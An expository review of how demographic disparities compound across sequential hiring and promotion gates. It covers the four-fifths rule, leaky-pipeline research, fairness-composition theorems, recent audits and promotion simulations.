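# Cumulative Disparity Across Sequential Selection Gates: Leaky-Pipeline Research and the Auditing of Multi-Stage AI Decisions

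## Selection in stages and how disparity is measured at each stage

Organisations rarely choose among many people in a single decision. An employer with thousands of applicants rejects most of them on their written applications, tests or interviews some of the rest, and makes an offer to a few. A university promotes its researchers one grade at a time. Each of these decisions is a *gate*, which lets some candidates continue and stops the others. A *pipeline* is a series of gates in which each gate receives only the *survivors*, the people who passed all the earlier ones. Software now scores, interviews or ranks candidates at several of the gates in hiring, and auditors who look for unequal treatment of women or ethnic minorities often examine one gate at a time.

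### A hiring pipeline and a promotion ladder

Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) give a detailed working example in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, which reports two experiments on the recruitment platform micro1 with real vacancies for software and data engineers. Candidates apply online, and a program scores how well the keywords in each résumé match the job description. The platform does not reject anyone automatically based on this score, but passes it to the recruiter with the résumé. If an employer set a cutoff on such a score, the score alone would determine who passed that gate.

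A large language model then interviews each candidate for 30 to 40 minutes. The interview covers every skill the job requires, with follow-up questions and, for technical roles, a short coding task. The candidate receives a rating for each skill, from "Not Familiar" to "Senior", and an overall score out of 100. In the first experiment, 4,323 people applied for four jobs. All of them were invited to the interview, and 1,108 completed it, so the largest loss at this stage came from applicants dropping out rather than being rejected. Such losses are called *attrition*, a term that covers leaving a selection process or a career by choice as well as by rejection.

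A recruiter then draws up a shortlist. Recruiters on the platform have no fixed rule or scoring rubric, and the length of the list depends on how many interview slots are available at the next stage. A recruiter can read every application when there are a few hundred, but the second experiment drew 34,493 for a single junior post. Aka and colleagues point out that recruiters cannot avoid shortcuts at that volume, such as looking mainly at people who cleared the platform's pass mark in the AI interview. The model's scores may therefore largely determine who is shortlisted, even though the recruiter formally decides. Last, a hiring manager who knows the field interviews the shortlisted candidates and passes or fails each one, often over several rounds, before anyone receives an offer.

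Promotion ladders also select people in stages, but over decades. Gaiaschi (2025), in *Breaking the glass door in academia?*, describes the Italian academic ladder between 2010 and 2020. Postdoctoral researchers competed for a three-year junior assistant professorship, which the university could extend by two years, then for a three-year senior one on the tenure track, then for associate and finally full professorships, though people could skip steps. To apply for an associate or full professorship, candidates needed a national qualification, which the ministry awarded using standard measures of individual performance. Universities then opened posts and chose among the qualified candidates. In a company, a line manager or promotion panel usually fills the university's role, and performance ratings take the place of the national qualification.

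### Measuring one gate

Take a single résumé screen with 200 applicants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 120 | 80 |
| Passed the screen | 60 | 28 |
| Qualified applicants | 72 | 32 |
| Qualified and passed | 54 | 24 |

A group's *pass rate* at a gate is the share of its candidates who get through, counting only those who reached the gate. Here it is 60/120, or 50%, for men and 28/80, or 35%, for women. The *impact ratio* is a group's pass rate divided by the highest group's pass rate, which for women is 35/50, or 0.70. With five ethnic groups at a gate, there would be four such ratios, one for each group other than the highest.

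The usual benchmark for the impact ratio comes from the 1978 US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which are part of the regulations of the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024). Under the *four-fifths rule*, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on one group whatever the employer intended. The women's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold. The legal standing of the guidelines is changing, though auditors can compute the ratio regardless. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rescission of the guidelines' interpretive parts for November 2026.

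The rule comes with a companion, because a ratio alone ignores how many people stand behind it. Under the guidelines a gap smaller than the rule's threshold can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and lacks statistical significance. The text prescribes no particular test. A common choice compares the two pass rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the gap that chance would tend to produce in groups of size $n_1$ and $n_2$:

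$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

where $p$ is the pass rate of everyone together. Analysts conventionally call a gap significant when $z$ exceeds about 2, since chance alone would produce so large a gap, in one direction or the other, only about one time in twenty. For the résumé screen $p$ is 88/200 = 0.44 and $z$ is about 2.1, so the gap is just significant.

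If we cut every count to a quarter, so that 15 of 30 men and 7 of 20 women pass, the impact ratio is still 0.70 but $z$ drops to about 1.0. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. If instead 50% of 12,000 men and 45% of 8,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but $z$ is close to 7. The ratio measures how big the gap is, while $z$ indicates how strong the evidence is that the gap isn't due to chance. That evidence tends to be weak at late gates, where few candidates remain.

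The impact ratio is based on a fairness criterion that computer scientists call *demographic parity*, which requires equal pass rates for all groups. The screen violates it by passing 50% of men and 35% of women. The four-fifths rule amounts to demographic parity with a tolerance. Another criterion, *equal opportunity*, requires equal pass rates only among the qualified. The screen satisfies this one because it passes 75% of qualified applicants in both groups (54 of 72 men and 24 of 32 women, from the last two rows of the table). Most of the gap in overall pass rates arises because 60% of the men are qualified, compared with 40% of the women.

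How much a comparison of qualified candidates shows depends on how they were labeled "qualified." An employer seldom learns how the people it rejected would have done the job. The label also depends on what candidates are supposed to be qualified for. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a person who has the skills for the job but a poor résumé, because nobody taught them to write a good one. An auditor of a résumé screen who defines "qualified" as having a good résumé will count this person's rejection as correct, while one who defines it as being able to do the job will count it as an error. A group with many such people will fare worse under the second definition. Demographic parity avoids this problem by ignoring merit, which is also the main complaint against it.

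### A bar or a number of places

Some gates pass everyone who meets a set standard, so one candidate's result does not depend on who else applied. The pass mark in micro1's AI interview works this way, as did the Italian national qualification. Other gates fill a fixed number of places. A recruiter with twenty interview slots chooses twenty people whether the pool is strong or weak, and a university with one open chair appoints one professor.

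The distinction matters for measurement because a fixed number of places ties the groups' pass rates together. In an example from Bower and colleagues, a company will interview 20 of 100 applicants, 90 from a majority group and 10 from a minority. Equal pass rates would give interviews to 18 majority and 2 minority applicants. If the company corrects for a bias against minority applicants by making their pass rate three times the majority's, the expected numbers become 15 and 5, so the three extra minority places come from the majority. If the company instead interviewed everyone who cleared a bar, it could pass three more minority applicants without rejecting any more majority applicants.

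When a gate has a fixed number of places, its pass rates also depend on what happened at earlier gates. If twice as many survivors reach the recruiter, the average pass rate halves, even though the recruiter's judgement has not changed. If the extra arrivals come mostly from one group and have strong files, the other group's pass rate can fall by more than half. An auditor therefore needs to know the pool as well as the scoring model to work out the pass rates at such a gate. The Uniform Guidelines also distinguish pass/fail screening from ranking, but in the context of justifying a test, where evidence good enough to support the first use may not be good enough to support the second.

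### Two denominators

Suppose the 60 men and 28 women who passed the résumé screen are interviewed, and the interviewer passes 15 of the men and 7 of the women. Both groups pass at a rate of 25%, so the *stage ratio*, the impact ratio at one gate computed only on those who reached it, is 1.0.

The *cumulative ratio* uses the same 15 men and 7 women but divides each number by all the men or women who entered at the start. The rates are 15/120, or 12.5%, for men and 7/80, or 8.75%, for women, so the ratio is 0.70. The interview neither increased nor reduced the women's disadvantage, so someone who audits only the interview will correctly report parity at that stage.

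A stage ratio requires records only of who reached a gate and who passed it, which the supplier of a single tool may well have. To calculate a cumulative ratio, someone has to know the group of every original applicant, including those who dropped out early, and track them all to the end. The guidelines similarly distinguish the "total selection process" from its "individual components", and call for examining the total first.

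### The leaky pipeline

Career researchers were counting survivors this way long before employers bought interviewing software. Planners at the US National Science Foundation had used a pipeline model since the 1970s to project the supply of scientists and engineers. Pawley and Hoegh (2011), in *Exploding Pipelines*, credit Sue Berryman with applying the image to the under-representation of women and people of colour. Berryman (1983), in *Who Will Do Science?*, a report for the Rockefeller Foundation, asked when the pool of scientific talent first forms during schooling and how it changes afterwards. Berryman also tried to separate two reasons for the shortage of women and minorities among holders of advanced degrees: fewer of them persisted to each degree, and those who did chose other fields. A 1988 report to the US Congress used the image of a leaking pipe, and later authors commonly cite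 a 1993 article by Joe Alper for the phrase "leaky pipeline". Speakers at the later New York conference that Smaglik reported on in *Exodus of Women From Science Is Jeopardizing Recent Gains* used "leaky pipe" as the name of an era.

The best-known numbers come from Sheila Widnall's 1988 presidential address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which the National Academies' *Entry into Science* reproduces. Widnall traced a hypothetical cohort of 2,000 boys and 2,000 girls from ninth grade (about age 14) to the doctorate. The rates and ratios below follow from those counts.

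| Step | Men left | Women left | Men's pass rate | Women's pass rate | Women's rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared for college science at school | 280 | 220 | 14% | 11% | 0.79 |
| Concentrated in science at college | 140 | 44 | 50% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Earned a science bachelor's degree | 46 | 20 | 33% | 45% | 1.38 |
| Earned a science or engineering doctorate | 5 | 1 | 11% | 5% | 0.46 |
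| Whole path from ninth grade | 5 | 1 | 0.25% | 0.05% | 0.20 |

The first four rows hold stage ratios, and the last holds the cumulative ratio, which is their product. Degree completion is the only stage where women had the higher rate. Women who had chosen science at college were more likely than the men to finish the degree, so under the strict definition the impact ratio at that stage is the men's, 0.72. Following one group through a pipeline requires keeping the same comparison group at every gate, as the table does, even though some ratios will then exceed 1. The evidence is thin by the doctorate stage, where one more woman with a doctorate would have raised the stage ratio from 0.46 to 0.92.

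In its modest form, the leaky-pipeline metaphor means only that a group's share falls from one career stage to the next. Gaiaschi quotes European figures for 2021 that fit this pattern. Women were 47.6% of new doctoral graduates, 46.8% of academic staff in the lowest of three grades, 42% in the middle grade and 29.7% in the top grade. But these figures compare different generations in the same year. The share falls partly because the full professors of 2021 earned their doctorates decades earlier, when fewer women did.

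The stronger claim, about rates of loss, is that women are more likely than men to leave science at multiple points between the start of college and academic tenure, as Miller and Wai (2015) put it. The title of their paper, *The bachelor's to Ph.D. STEM pipeline no longer leaks more women*, indicates that this no longer holds at every stage. Other researchers have criticised the pipeline metaphor itself. Even where loss rates differ, they show where the loss occurs but not why. Gaiaschi points out that detecting discrimination requires comparing men and women who are otherwise equivalent, which descriptive counts do not do. The impact ratios in an audit do not make that comparison either.

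In 2017, Bower and colleagues described earlier research on algorithmic fairness as concerned with one decision at a time, and asked how the fairness of each stage contributes to the fairness of the final outcome. An employer whose résumé screen, AI interview, shortlist and final interview have each passed an audit needs to know whether the pipeline as a whole could still be unacceptable, and whether forty years of research on careers can help detect this.

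## How disparities at successive gates combine

A pipeline can fail the four-fifths rule by a wide margin even when every one of its gates satisfies it. The reason is arithmetic. Take two groups, A and B, with pass rates $a_i$ and $b_i$ at gate $i$. Of $N$ applicants from group A, $Na_1$ survive the first gate, $Na_1a_2$ survive the second, and $Na_1a_2\cdots a_k$ survive the last of $k$ gates. Dividing by $N$ gives the group's rate of selection from first application to final choice. The same steps give B's rate, so the cumulative ratio is

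$$R = \frac{b_1b_2\cdots b_k}{a_1a_2\cdots a_k} = \frac{b_1}{a_1}\times\frac{b_2}{a_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{b_k}{a_k} = s_1s_2\cdots s_k$$

where $s_i$ is the stage ratio of B to A at gate $i$. The cumulative ratio is the product of the stage ratios.

This is an identity, so it holds for any set of records, including those where the same people tend to do well at several gates. The later pass rates already reflect that tendency because they cover only people who passed the earlier gates. But the records must count everyone who drops out between gates. On the micro1 platform, where most applicants never completed the AI interview, a product calculated only from the decisions of recruiters and software would omit any difference in dropout rates between the groups.

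### Four gates that each satisfy the rule

Suppose 10,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a set of jobs and face four gates. At every gate, B's pass rate is 85% of A's.

| Gate | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | A left | B left | Stage ratio | Cumulative ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Résumé screen | 50% | 42.5% | 5,000 | 4,250 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AI interview | 50% | 42.5% | 2,500 | 1,806 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
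| Shortlist | 40% | 34% | 1,000 | 614 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Final interview | 50% | 42.5% | 500 | 261 | 0.85 | 0.52 |

An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule to each gate separately would pass all four. Yet an applicant from group B is only 52% as likely to be hired as an applicant from group A, and the cumulative ratio is already below 0.8 after the second gate. Group B makes up half of the applicants but 34% of those hired.

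This result depends only on the size and number of the stage ratios, so A's own pass rates cancel out and the order of the gates does not affect it. Four gates that passed 90% of A and 76.5% of B would also give 0.52, although far more people from both groups would get through. Four gates at 0.80 would each satisfy the rule but together give 0.41. To keep the cumulative ratio at or above 0.8 over $k$ equal gates, each stage ratio must be at least $0.8^{1/k}$, which is 0.89 for two gates, 0.95 for four and 0.98 for ten.

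In 2017 Bower and colleagues left open whether a little unfairness at the start of a pipeline would become a lot by the end. For gates in series, multiplying the ratios from each gate gives part of the answer. If the ratio is 0.85 at the first gate and the other three have exact parity, the final ratio is still 0.85. The early disparity stays the same size in relative terms and grows only if there are further shortfalls at later gates.

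Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln R = \ln s_1 + \ln s_2 + \cdots + \ln s_k$$

A gate contributes zero at parity, a negative number for a shortfall, and a positive number for an advantage. On this scale the four-fifths threshold is −0.22. Each gate in the example contributes −0.16, so the first gate brings the total almost three quarters of the way to the threshold.

The sum is more useful when the gates differ. In Widnall's hypothetical cohort of schoolchildren, the four steps from ninth grade to the doctorate contribute −0.24, −0.92, +0.32 and −0.78, for a total of about −1.61, or a ratio of 0.20. The largest term is the choice of field at college, and women's higher rate of completing the science degree offsets about a third of it.

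### Gates that nearly everyone passes

Small gaps are easiest to overlook where pass rates are high. Suppose a process has 20 steps, such as yearly contract renewals, and 98% of group A and 96% of group B pass each one. The ratio of B's pass rate to A's is about 0.98 at each step, which hardly any auditor would question. But the cumulative ratio drops below 0.8 at the eleventh step and reaches 0.66 after the twentieth, when 67% of A and 44% of B remain.

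The same figures look much worse as rates of loss. At each step 2% of A and 4% of B leave, so a member of B is twice as likely to leave. The four-fifths rule is very insensitive here. If 98% of A pass a gate, the impact ratio falls below 0.8 only when B's pass rate is under 78.4%, and at that point B's rejection rate is almost eleven times A's.

When few people pass, the ratio of rejection rates hides the gap. If 2% of A and 1% of B get through, B's chance is half of A's, but the rejection rates are 98% and 99%, a ratio of 1.01. In the four-gate example, the rejection ratio is 1.15 at the first gate but only 1.03 over the whole pipeline, where 95% of A and 97.4% of B fail to get a job.

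Only pass rates multiply along a pipeline, because an applicant must pass every gate to reach the end but can be rejected at any one of them. A rejection ratio can make a gap easier to see at a single gate where most applicants pass, but multiplying rejection ratios across gates gives a meaningless number. Differences in percentage points don't combine simply either. In the four-gate example, the gap between the groups is 7.5 points at the first gate but 2.4 points from application to job, because so few people from either group are hired.

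### Exact parity and tolerated shortfalls

If every stage ratio is 1, the product is 1. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) proved this in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, which introduced what they believed to be the first concrete set of fairness definitions for multistage selection. In their model, some facts about a candidate are available only at later gates, as an interview reveals things that a résumé does not. They call a selection *locally fair* if, at every gate, the candidates who reached it pass at the same rate in both groups. They call it *globally fair* if the same share of each group's original applicants is finally selected, regardless of the pass rates at individual gates.

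Selection that is fair at every gate (local fairness) is fair overall (global fairness), but the reverse need not hold. Emelianov and colleagues also show that if groups' rates are equal at every gate when measured among the candidates who reached it, they are equal when measured among the original applicants, and vice versa. The proof covers both demographic parity and equal opportunity, as long as the same definition of a good candidate applies at every gate.

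So exact parity at each gate is preserved across any number of gates. If the rule tolerates some shortfall at each gate, those shortfalls can compound, and the two ways of counting can give different results. The four-gate example meets the four-fifths rule at every gate when the count starts from the survivors of the previous gate, but fails it from the second gate onwards when the count starts from the original applicants.

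The guarantee applies only if parity holds among the people who reach each gate. A test that passes both groups at equal rates in a general sample may not do so among people who have already passed an earlier gate. This example is adapted from *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018). Every member of group B has a 75% chance of passing a test. In group A, half have a 50% chance and half are certain to pass, so A's pass rate is also 75%. If those who pass must take a second such test, about 56% of B and 62.5% of A pass both, because two-thirds of the A members who reach the second test are certain to pass it. The stage ratio is 1.0 at the first test and 0.90 at the second.

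Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2019), in *Efficient candidate screening under multiple tests and implications for fairness*, model an employer who estimates skill from several imperfect tests. They prove that when the tests are noisier for one group, an employer who gives both groups the same number of tests and applies the same decision rule cannot get the same outcomes for both.

### What parity at every gate can cost

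Since local fairness is the stricter requirement, the best locally fair selection can never be better than the best globally fair one. Emelianov and colleagues measure quality by *precision*, the share of the people finally selected who are good candidates. Their *price of local fairness* is the precision of the best globally fair selection divided by the precision of the best locally fair one. A price of 1 means that requiring parity at every gate lowers precision no further than global fairness does. They prove that the price cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of applicants finally selected, so a pipeline that selects 30% has a maximum price of 1/0.3, or 3.33.

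The paper measures the price on three public datasets of incomes, criminal defendants and credit applicants. It reduces each dataset to six two-valued features and splits these artificially between two gates. The price reaches 1.6 in some combinations. The introduction describes this as a 60% reduction in precision, but that percentage is calculated from the wrong base. If 80 of every 100 people in the globally fair selection are good candidates and the price is 1.6, the locally fair selection has 50 per 100. That is a reduction of 37.5%, and the 60% is the increase from 50 to 80.

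They also measured how unequal the first gate becomes when the selector has to be fair only at the end. Their measure, *violation of local fairness*, is the difference between the groups' pass rates at the first gate in the best globally fair selection, and it reached 0.6, or 60 percentage points. With a final selection rate of 30% for both groups, a gap that large could arise if the first gate passed 90% of A and 30% of B, and the second passed a third of A's survivors and all of B's. The ratio of B's pass rate to A's would be 0.33 at the first gate and 3.0 at the second, but an auditor who looked only at the final selection would find parity.

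Both measures depend on when the selector learns a candidate's group. If the selector learns it at the first gate, the price is usually low and the violation usually high. If the selector learns it at the second gate, the price tends to rise and the violation to fall. Emelianov and colleagues suggest that a locally fair selector who cannot yet see a candidate's group must choose conservatively, while a globally fair one can compensate later.

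The figures of 1.6 and 0.6 are extremes from many runs. In most combinations at least one of the two measures was small, though in a few both were large. The model also assumes a selector who knows exactly how candidates' features relate to their quality, and none of the datasets describes a hiring process. The experiments show that requiring parity at every gate can cause large losses, but an employer could not use them to estimate its own loss.

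### When the gates apply different standards

Equal opportunity is harder to carry through a pipeline, because two gates may have different ideas of who is qualified. Bower and colleagues worked through the case of an interview gate followed by a hiring gate. Let $Q$ mean that a person is qualified for the job, $I$ that the person gets an interview and $H$ that the person gets the job. Suppose that among qualified applicants the minority's pass rate at the interview gate is at least $1+\varepsilon$ times the majority's, and that among qualified interviewees its pass rate at the hiring gate is at least $1+\delta$ times the majority's. Then

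$$P_{\text{min}}(H\mid Q) = P_{\text{min}}(I\mid Q)\,P_{\text{min}}(H\mid I,Q) \ge (1+\varepsilon)(1+\delta)\,P_{\text{maj}}(H\mid Q)$$

This is the product rule restricted to qualified candidates. Bower and colleagues wrote the definition for boosts, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, so that an employer could correct for a known bias. The proof also holds for shortfalls. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both −0.15, the guaranteed minimum is $0.85^2$, or about 0.72.

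The rule assumes that nobody gets the job without an interview, which is usually safe. The term $P(I\mid Q)$ requires a stronger assumption, that the interview gate is fair among people qualified for the *job*. Whoever runs that gate may be checking something else, such as résumé quality.

Suppose 100 job-qualified people from each group apply, and 90 of those in A have a good résumé but only 60 of those in B do. The screen passes 80% of the good résumés in both groups and none of the others, so by its own standard, a good résumé, it satisfies equal opportunity exactly. It passes 72 job-qualified people from A and 48 from B. The hiring gate then selects half of the job-qualified people who reach it from each group, 36 and 24, so it also satisfies equal opportunity exactly. The cumulative ratio among job-qualified applicants is still only 0.67 (24/36).

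In this example, each gate has a ratio of exactly 1.0 by its own standard, so the whole disparity comes from the mismatch between the two standards and none from a tolerance at either gate. The theorem of Emelianov and colleagues does not cover this case, because their model assumes a single definition of a good candidate. Bower and colleagues think that assumption is reasonable when one organisation controls both gates. It is harder to defend when an employer buys its résumé screen from a supplier that knows little about who later does well in the job.

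### Biases that offset each other

The product of the ratios at successive gates can equal 1 even when none of the ratios does. Bower and colleagues illustrate this by extending their example of 90 majority and 10 minority applicants with a second gate, at which the company hires two of its 20 interviewees. The table below restates their four cases as ratios of the minority's pass rate to the majority's.

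| Ratio at interview gate | Ratio at hiring gate | Expected interviews (majority, minority) | Expected hires (majority, minority) | Cumulative ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 15, 5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 18, 2 | 1.5, 0.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 15, 5 | 1.8, 0.2 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 19.3, 0.7 | 1.8, 0.2 | 1 |

In the first two rows the company boosts the minority's pass rate at one gate, and the expected hires are the same whichever gate it chooses. In the last two rows a boost at one gate cancels a bias at the other. The final hires show parity, although the minority had a third of the majority's pass rate at one of the gates. (The original table gives $\varepsilon$ as 2 and −0.666, outside the range in the paper's own definition, but the arithmetic is sound.)

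These are averages over many rounds of hiring. In the last row, each minority applicant has about a 7% chance of an interview, and if those chances were independent, nearly half of all rounds would have no minority interviewee. In those rounds, no preference at the hiring gate could help minority applicants. Bower and colleagues similarly note that if only one or two minority candidates get interviews, the most the company can do later is hire them.

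A later gate can make up for an earlier shortfall only if enough people from the disadvantaged group remain. After three gates in the main example, 1,000 people from A and 614 from B are left. The final interview passes 50% of A, so it could restore parity by passing 81% of B. If it passed 70% of A, parity would require passing 700 people from B, but only 614 remain.

### Fairness between individuals

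Dwork and Ilvento studied the general case of a system built from fair parts. They worked mainly with *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a decision have similar chances. A number between 0 and 1 expresses how different two people are, and their chances may differ by at most that number.

If two candidates are 0.2 apart, a gate can pass the first with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7 and stay within the limit. If a second, independent gate does the same, their chances of passing both are 0.81 and 0.49, a gap of 0.32. Dwork and Ilvento prove that whenever the gap allowed between two people at each gate is at least as large as the gap allowed in the final outcome, there are two gates that each stay within their own limit but together exceed the final one.

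One of their examples also shows a weakness in limiting differences rather than ratios. Two candidates have a 90% and a 50% chance of passing each gate, so the permitted gap is 40 percentage points. The gap between their chances of surviving all the gates so far exceeds this limit from the second gate to the eighth and is back within it at the ninth. By then their chances are 39% and 0.2%, so one is nearly 200 times as likely to get through as the other. The gap has narrowed only because the stronger candidate is now also unlikely to get through.

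Their university example involves a mismatch of standards like the one between résumé and job. The admissions office admits ten equally able students. The aid office, which has limited funds, gives each of them the same chance of a full grant. Students with other means can attend without the grant, while the rest need it to attend. Both offices acted evenly by their own measures, yet equally able students have different chances of attending.

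Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components without understanding the whole system is not enough "to safely draw either positive or negative conclusions" about its fairness. Negative conclusions can also be wrong because a gate with a poor stage ratio may belong to a pipeline that ends in parity, as in the last two rows of the hiring table.

Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) followed up with *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, which considers gates that compare the remaining candidates with one another. For example, a company might pick a team and later promote its best performer. It could give minority candidates a fair chance of joining a team while nearly always placing them beside a more qualified majority colleague. Each promotion would be fair within its team, but minority employees would still rarely win one. Under such arrangements, there is no upper limit to how unfair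 a two-gate pipeline can be.

The group product rule still holds in this case. If an auditor pooled promotions from all the teams, the minority's stage ratio would be close to zero, but checking each team separately would miss the disparity.

### Decisions side by side and decisions over time

The product rule applies when a candidate has to pass every gate, but job seekers usually apply to several employers and need only one offer. Dwork and Ilvento also study this arrangement, and show that the chances of at least one acceptance eventually converge as the number of decisions grows. If each employer ran the four-gate pipeline independently, 40% of A and 23% of B would have at least one offer after 10 applications, a ratio of 0.58. After 50 applications, 92% and 73% would, a ratio of 0.79. Repeated applications therefore reduce the disparity slowly, and reduce it less if employers make similar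 decisions.

Even exact parity in each round of selection does not guarantee parity when separate rounds are pooled. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) shows that the difference between groups' acceptance rates can be zero in every period but arbitrarily close to 1 when the periods are combined. Suppose 99 people from group A and one from group B apply in the first week, and all of them pass. In the second week, one person from A and 99 from B apply, and none of them pass. The groups have equal pass rates in each week, but over both weeks 99% of A and 1% of B pass. An auditor who combines many vacancies into one ratio can run into the same problem.

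In other research on sequential decisions, disparities grow through feedback instead of filtering. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, study lending decisions that change the credit scores people have when they next apply. They cite earlier findings that fairness in every round may not produce fairness over the whole period. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, examine how lending decisions limit what a lender learns. A bank never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so it can remain most uncertain about the groups it has lent to least. In both cases, earlier decisions change later applicants or the model used to assess them, an effect that multiplying stage ratios for a single intake cannot capture.

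### Recent measurements

The algebra has changed little since the 2017–2020 papers, and newer work has mostly added measurements of what happens inside multi-stage systems. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built simulated hiring committees from language-model agents. A committee of three agents screened each résumé, and a second committee of three executive agents considered those that passed. Matched versions of each résumé had the same experience and skills but different names, ages, universities or career gaps. The researchers used more than 311,000 records to compute the gap between groups at the first stage and the gap at the second among candidates who reached it.

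Final hiring rates were often fairly balanced even though the earlier steps were not. Career gaps, for example, led agents to express suspicion in their private assessments and request sceptical follow-up enquiries, but had little effect on who got hired. On the researchers' normalised scale, the signs of unfairness were 2.7 to 4.7 times as strong in the process as in the outcomes, depending on the model. These multiples support the narrow point that treatment can be unequal even when final rates are balanced. They don't measure how many candidates each group lost, because the scale combines votes and scores with the wording of the agents' assessments.

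*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited a seven-stage pipeline at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, using about 497,000 candidate–vacancy pairs. Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, which implies that their overall hiring rate was about 0.93 of men's. Their shortlisting rate was 0.76 of men's for full-time jobs and 1.03 for part-time jobs, so some of the balance in the total came from combining different kinds of job. Age groups also differed more at shortlisting than in final hiring, so some gaps shrank between those stages.

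Origin showed the opposite pattern. Analysts at the agency shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates and 5.80% of candidates from other EU countries, a ratio of 0.565. At the next step, forwarding to employers, the rates were 0.518% and 0.200%, a ratio of 0.386. Galdón-Clavell treats these figures as indicative only, because 14.5% of records lacked a country of origin and the data did not include language skills or qualifications.

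The audit does not specify the denominator of its forwarding rates, so it is unclear how much disparity the second step added. If the rates are shares of all the original pairings, 0.386 is the cumulative ratio, and the stage ratio for forwarding alone is 0.386/0.565, or 0.68. If they are shares of shortlisted candidates only, 0.386 is the stage ratio, and the cumulative ratio is 0.565 × 0.386, or 0.22.

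## Simulations of small biases repeated up a promotion ladder

Simulations of promotion start with a small difference in how evaluators rate men and women and calculate how many women reach the top, whereas multiplying stage ratios along a pipeline takes each ratio as given. The best known is *Male-Female Differences: A Computer Simulation*, a two-page article that Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich published in *American Psychologist* in 1996. People often cite it to show that tiny biases add up to large gaps.

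### A company of eight levels

The simulated company has 500 people on its lowest level and 350, 200, 150, 100, 75, 40 and 10 on the levels above. Men and women start in equal numbers. Everyone receives a performance rating, with men's ratings slightly higher on average but equally spread out. A random share of the staff then leaves. The highest-rated people on the level below fill each gap, which opens posts further down, and new recruits fill the lowest level. Then the cycle repeats. *Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) kept the same level sizes in a later model.

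Martell, Lane and Emrich set the rating difference by the share of the variance in ratings that sex explains, and tried 1% and 5%. If that share is $r^2$ and the groups are equally large, the gap between their averages, in standard deviations, is

$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

which gives 0.20 for 1% and 0.46 for 5%. Later authors usually quote the outcome as 35% women on the top level in the first case and 29% in the second.

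The table below converts one per cent of the variance into impact ratios, which make the effect look larger. It assumes normally distributed ratings and a single cutoff for everyone. In the last column, men and women have the same average rating, but men's ratings are 20% more spread out.

| Women's pass rate | Ratio if sex explains 1% | Ratio if sex explains 5% | Ratio if men's spread is 20% wider |
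|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 16% | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 2.3% | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| 0.13% | 0.53 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

The 5% bias fails the four-fifths rule at a single gate, even one that half the women pass. The 1% bias satisfies the rule at that gate but fails it if the gate is selective enough. Whether a bias seems tiny therefore depends partly on the unit of measurement, because a difference that explains very little of the variation between individuals can be a large difference in pass rates.

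The company's pyramid shape adds to this. If 15% of the people at each level leave per cycle, there are enough vacancies to promote about a third of the remaining people at the lowest level, but only about 4% of those just below the top. The same rating gap therefore puts women at the greatest disadvantage at the last step.

### Six biases over many projects

Du and colleagues replaced the single rating with a long series of projects. On each turn, employees work alone or in pairs, and each project is equally likely to succeed or fail, regardless of who does it. A success adds about 10 points to a person's "perceived promotability" and a failure subtracts about 10. At intervals, 15% of each level leave at random and the people with the most points move up. Without bias, every level stays half women.

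They then added six biases, drawn from experiments and workplace data. Four give women less credit for a success and more blame for a failure, both on individual projects and in mixed-gender pairs. In the fifth, one woman in ten sometimes complains about unfair treatment and loses a tenth of her points for it. In the sixth, women need 20% more successes than the average eligible man to get a "stretch" project, which counts three times as much as an ordinary one.

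Some of the underlying research found much larger effects than the model uses. In one study that Du and colleagues cite, each co-authored paper raised male economists' probability of tenure by 8.2% and female economists' by 5.6%. In the model, gender explains about 2% of the variance in credit for a project, within the 1% to 5% range that a meta-analysis reported for hiring decisions. This means women receive about 3% less credit for a success and 3% more blame for a failure. With all six biases in place, men ended up with 84% of the top posts.

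So small a discount can matter this much because it always points the same way. A woman falls about 0.3 points further behind an otherwise identical man on every project, whether it succeeds or fails. After $n$ projects the average gap is $0.3n$. Good and bad luck partly cancel, so the spread of points among people who have done $n$ projects grows only as $10\sqrt{n}$. In standard deviations the gap is

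$$\frac{0.3n}{10\sqrt{n}} = 0.03\sqrt{n}$$

or 0.15 after 25 projects, 0.30 after 100 and 0.60 after 400. Gender then explains about 0.6%, 2% and 8% of the variance in people's points. (This simple calculation starts everyone with equal points and ignores departures and promotions.)

Stretch projects can transform a career, but only the top 10% of staff by points are eligible for them. In the simulation, bias in assigning these projects reduced the number of women at the top but affected too few people to change the other levels much. The biases women met most often had the strongest overall effect. Among women who rose high, discounted successes mattered more than penalised failures because these women had more successes to discount. They also had better records than the men at their level because they had needed more successes to earn the same number of points.

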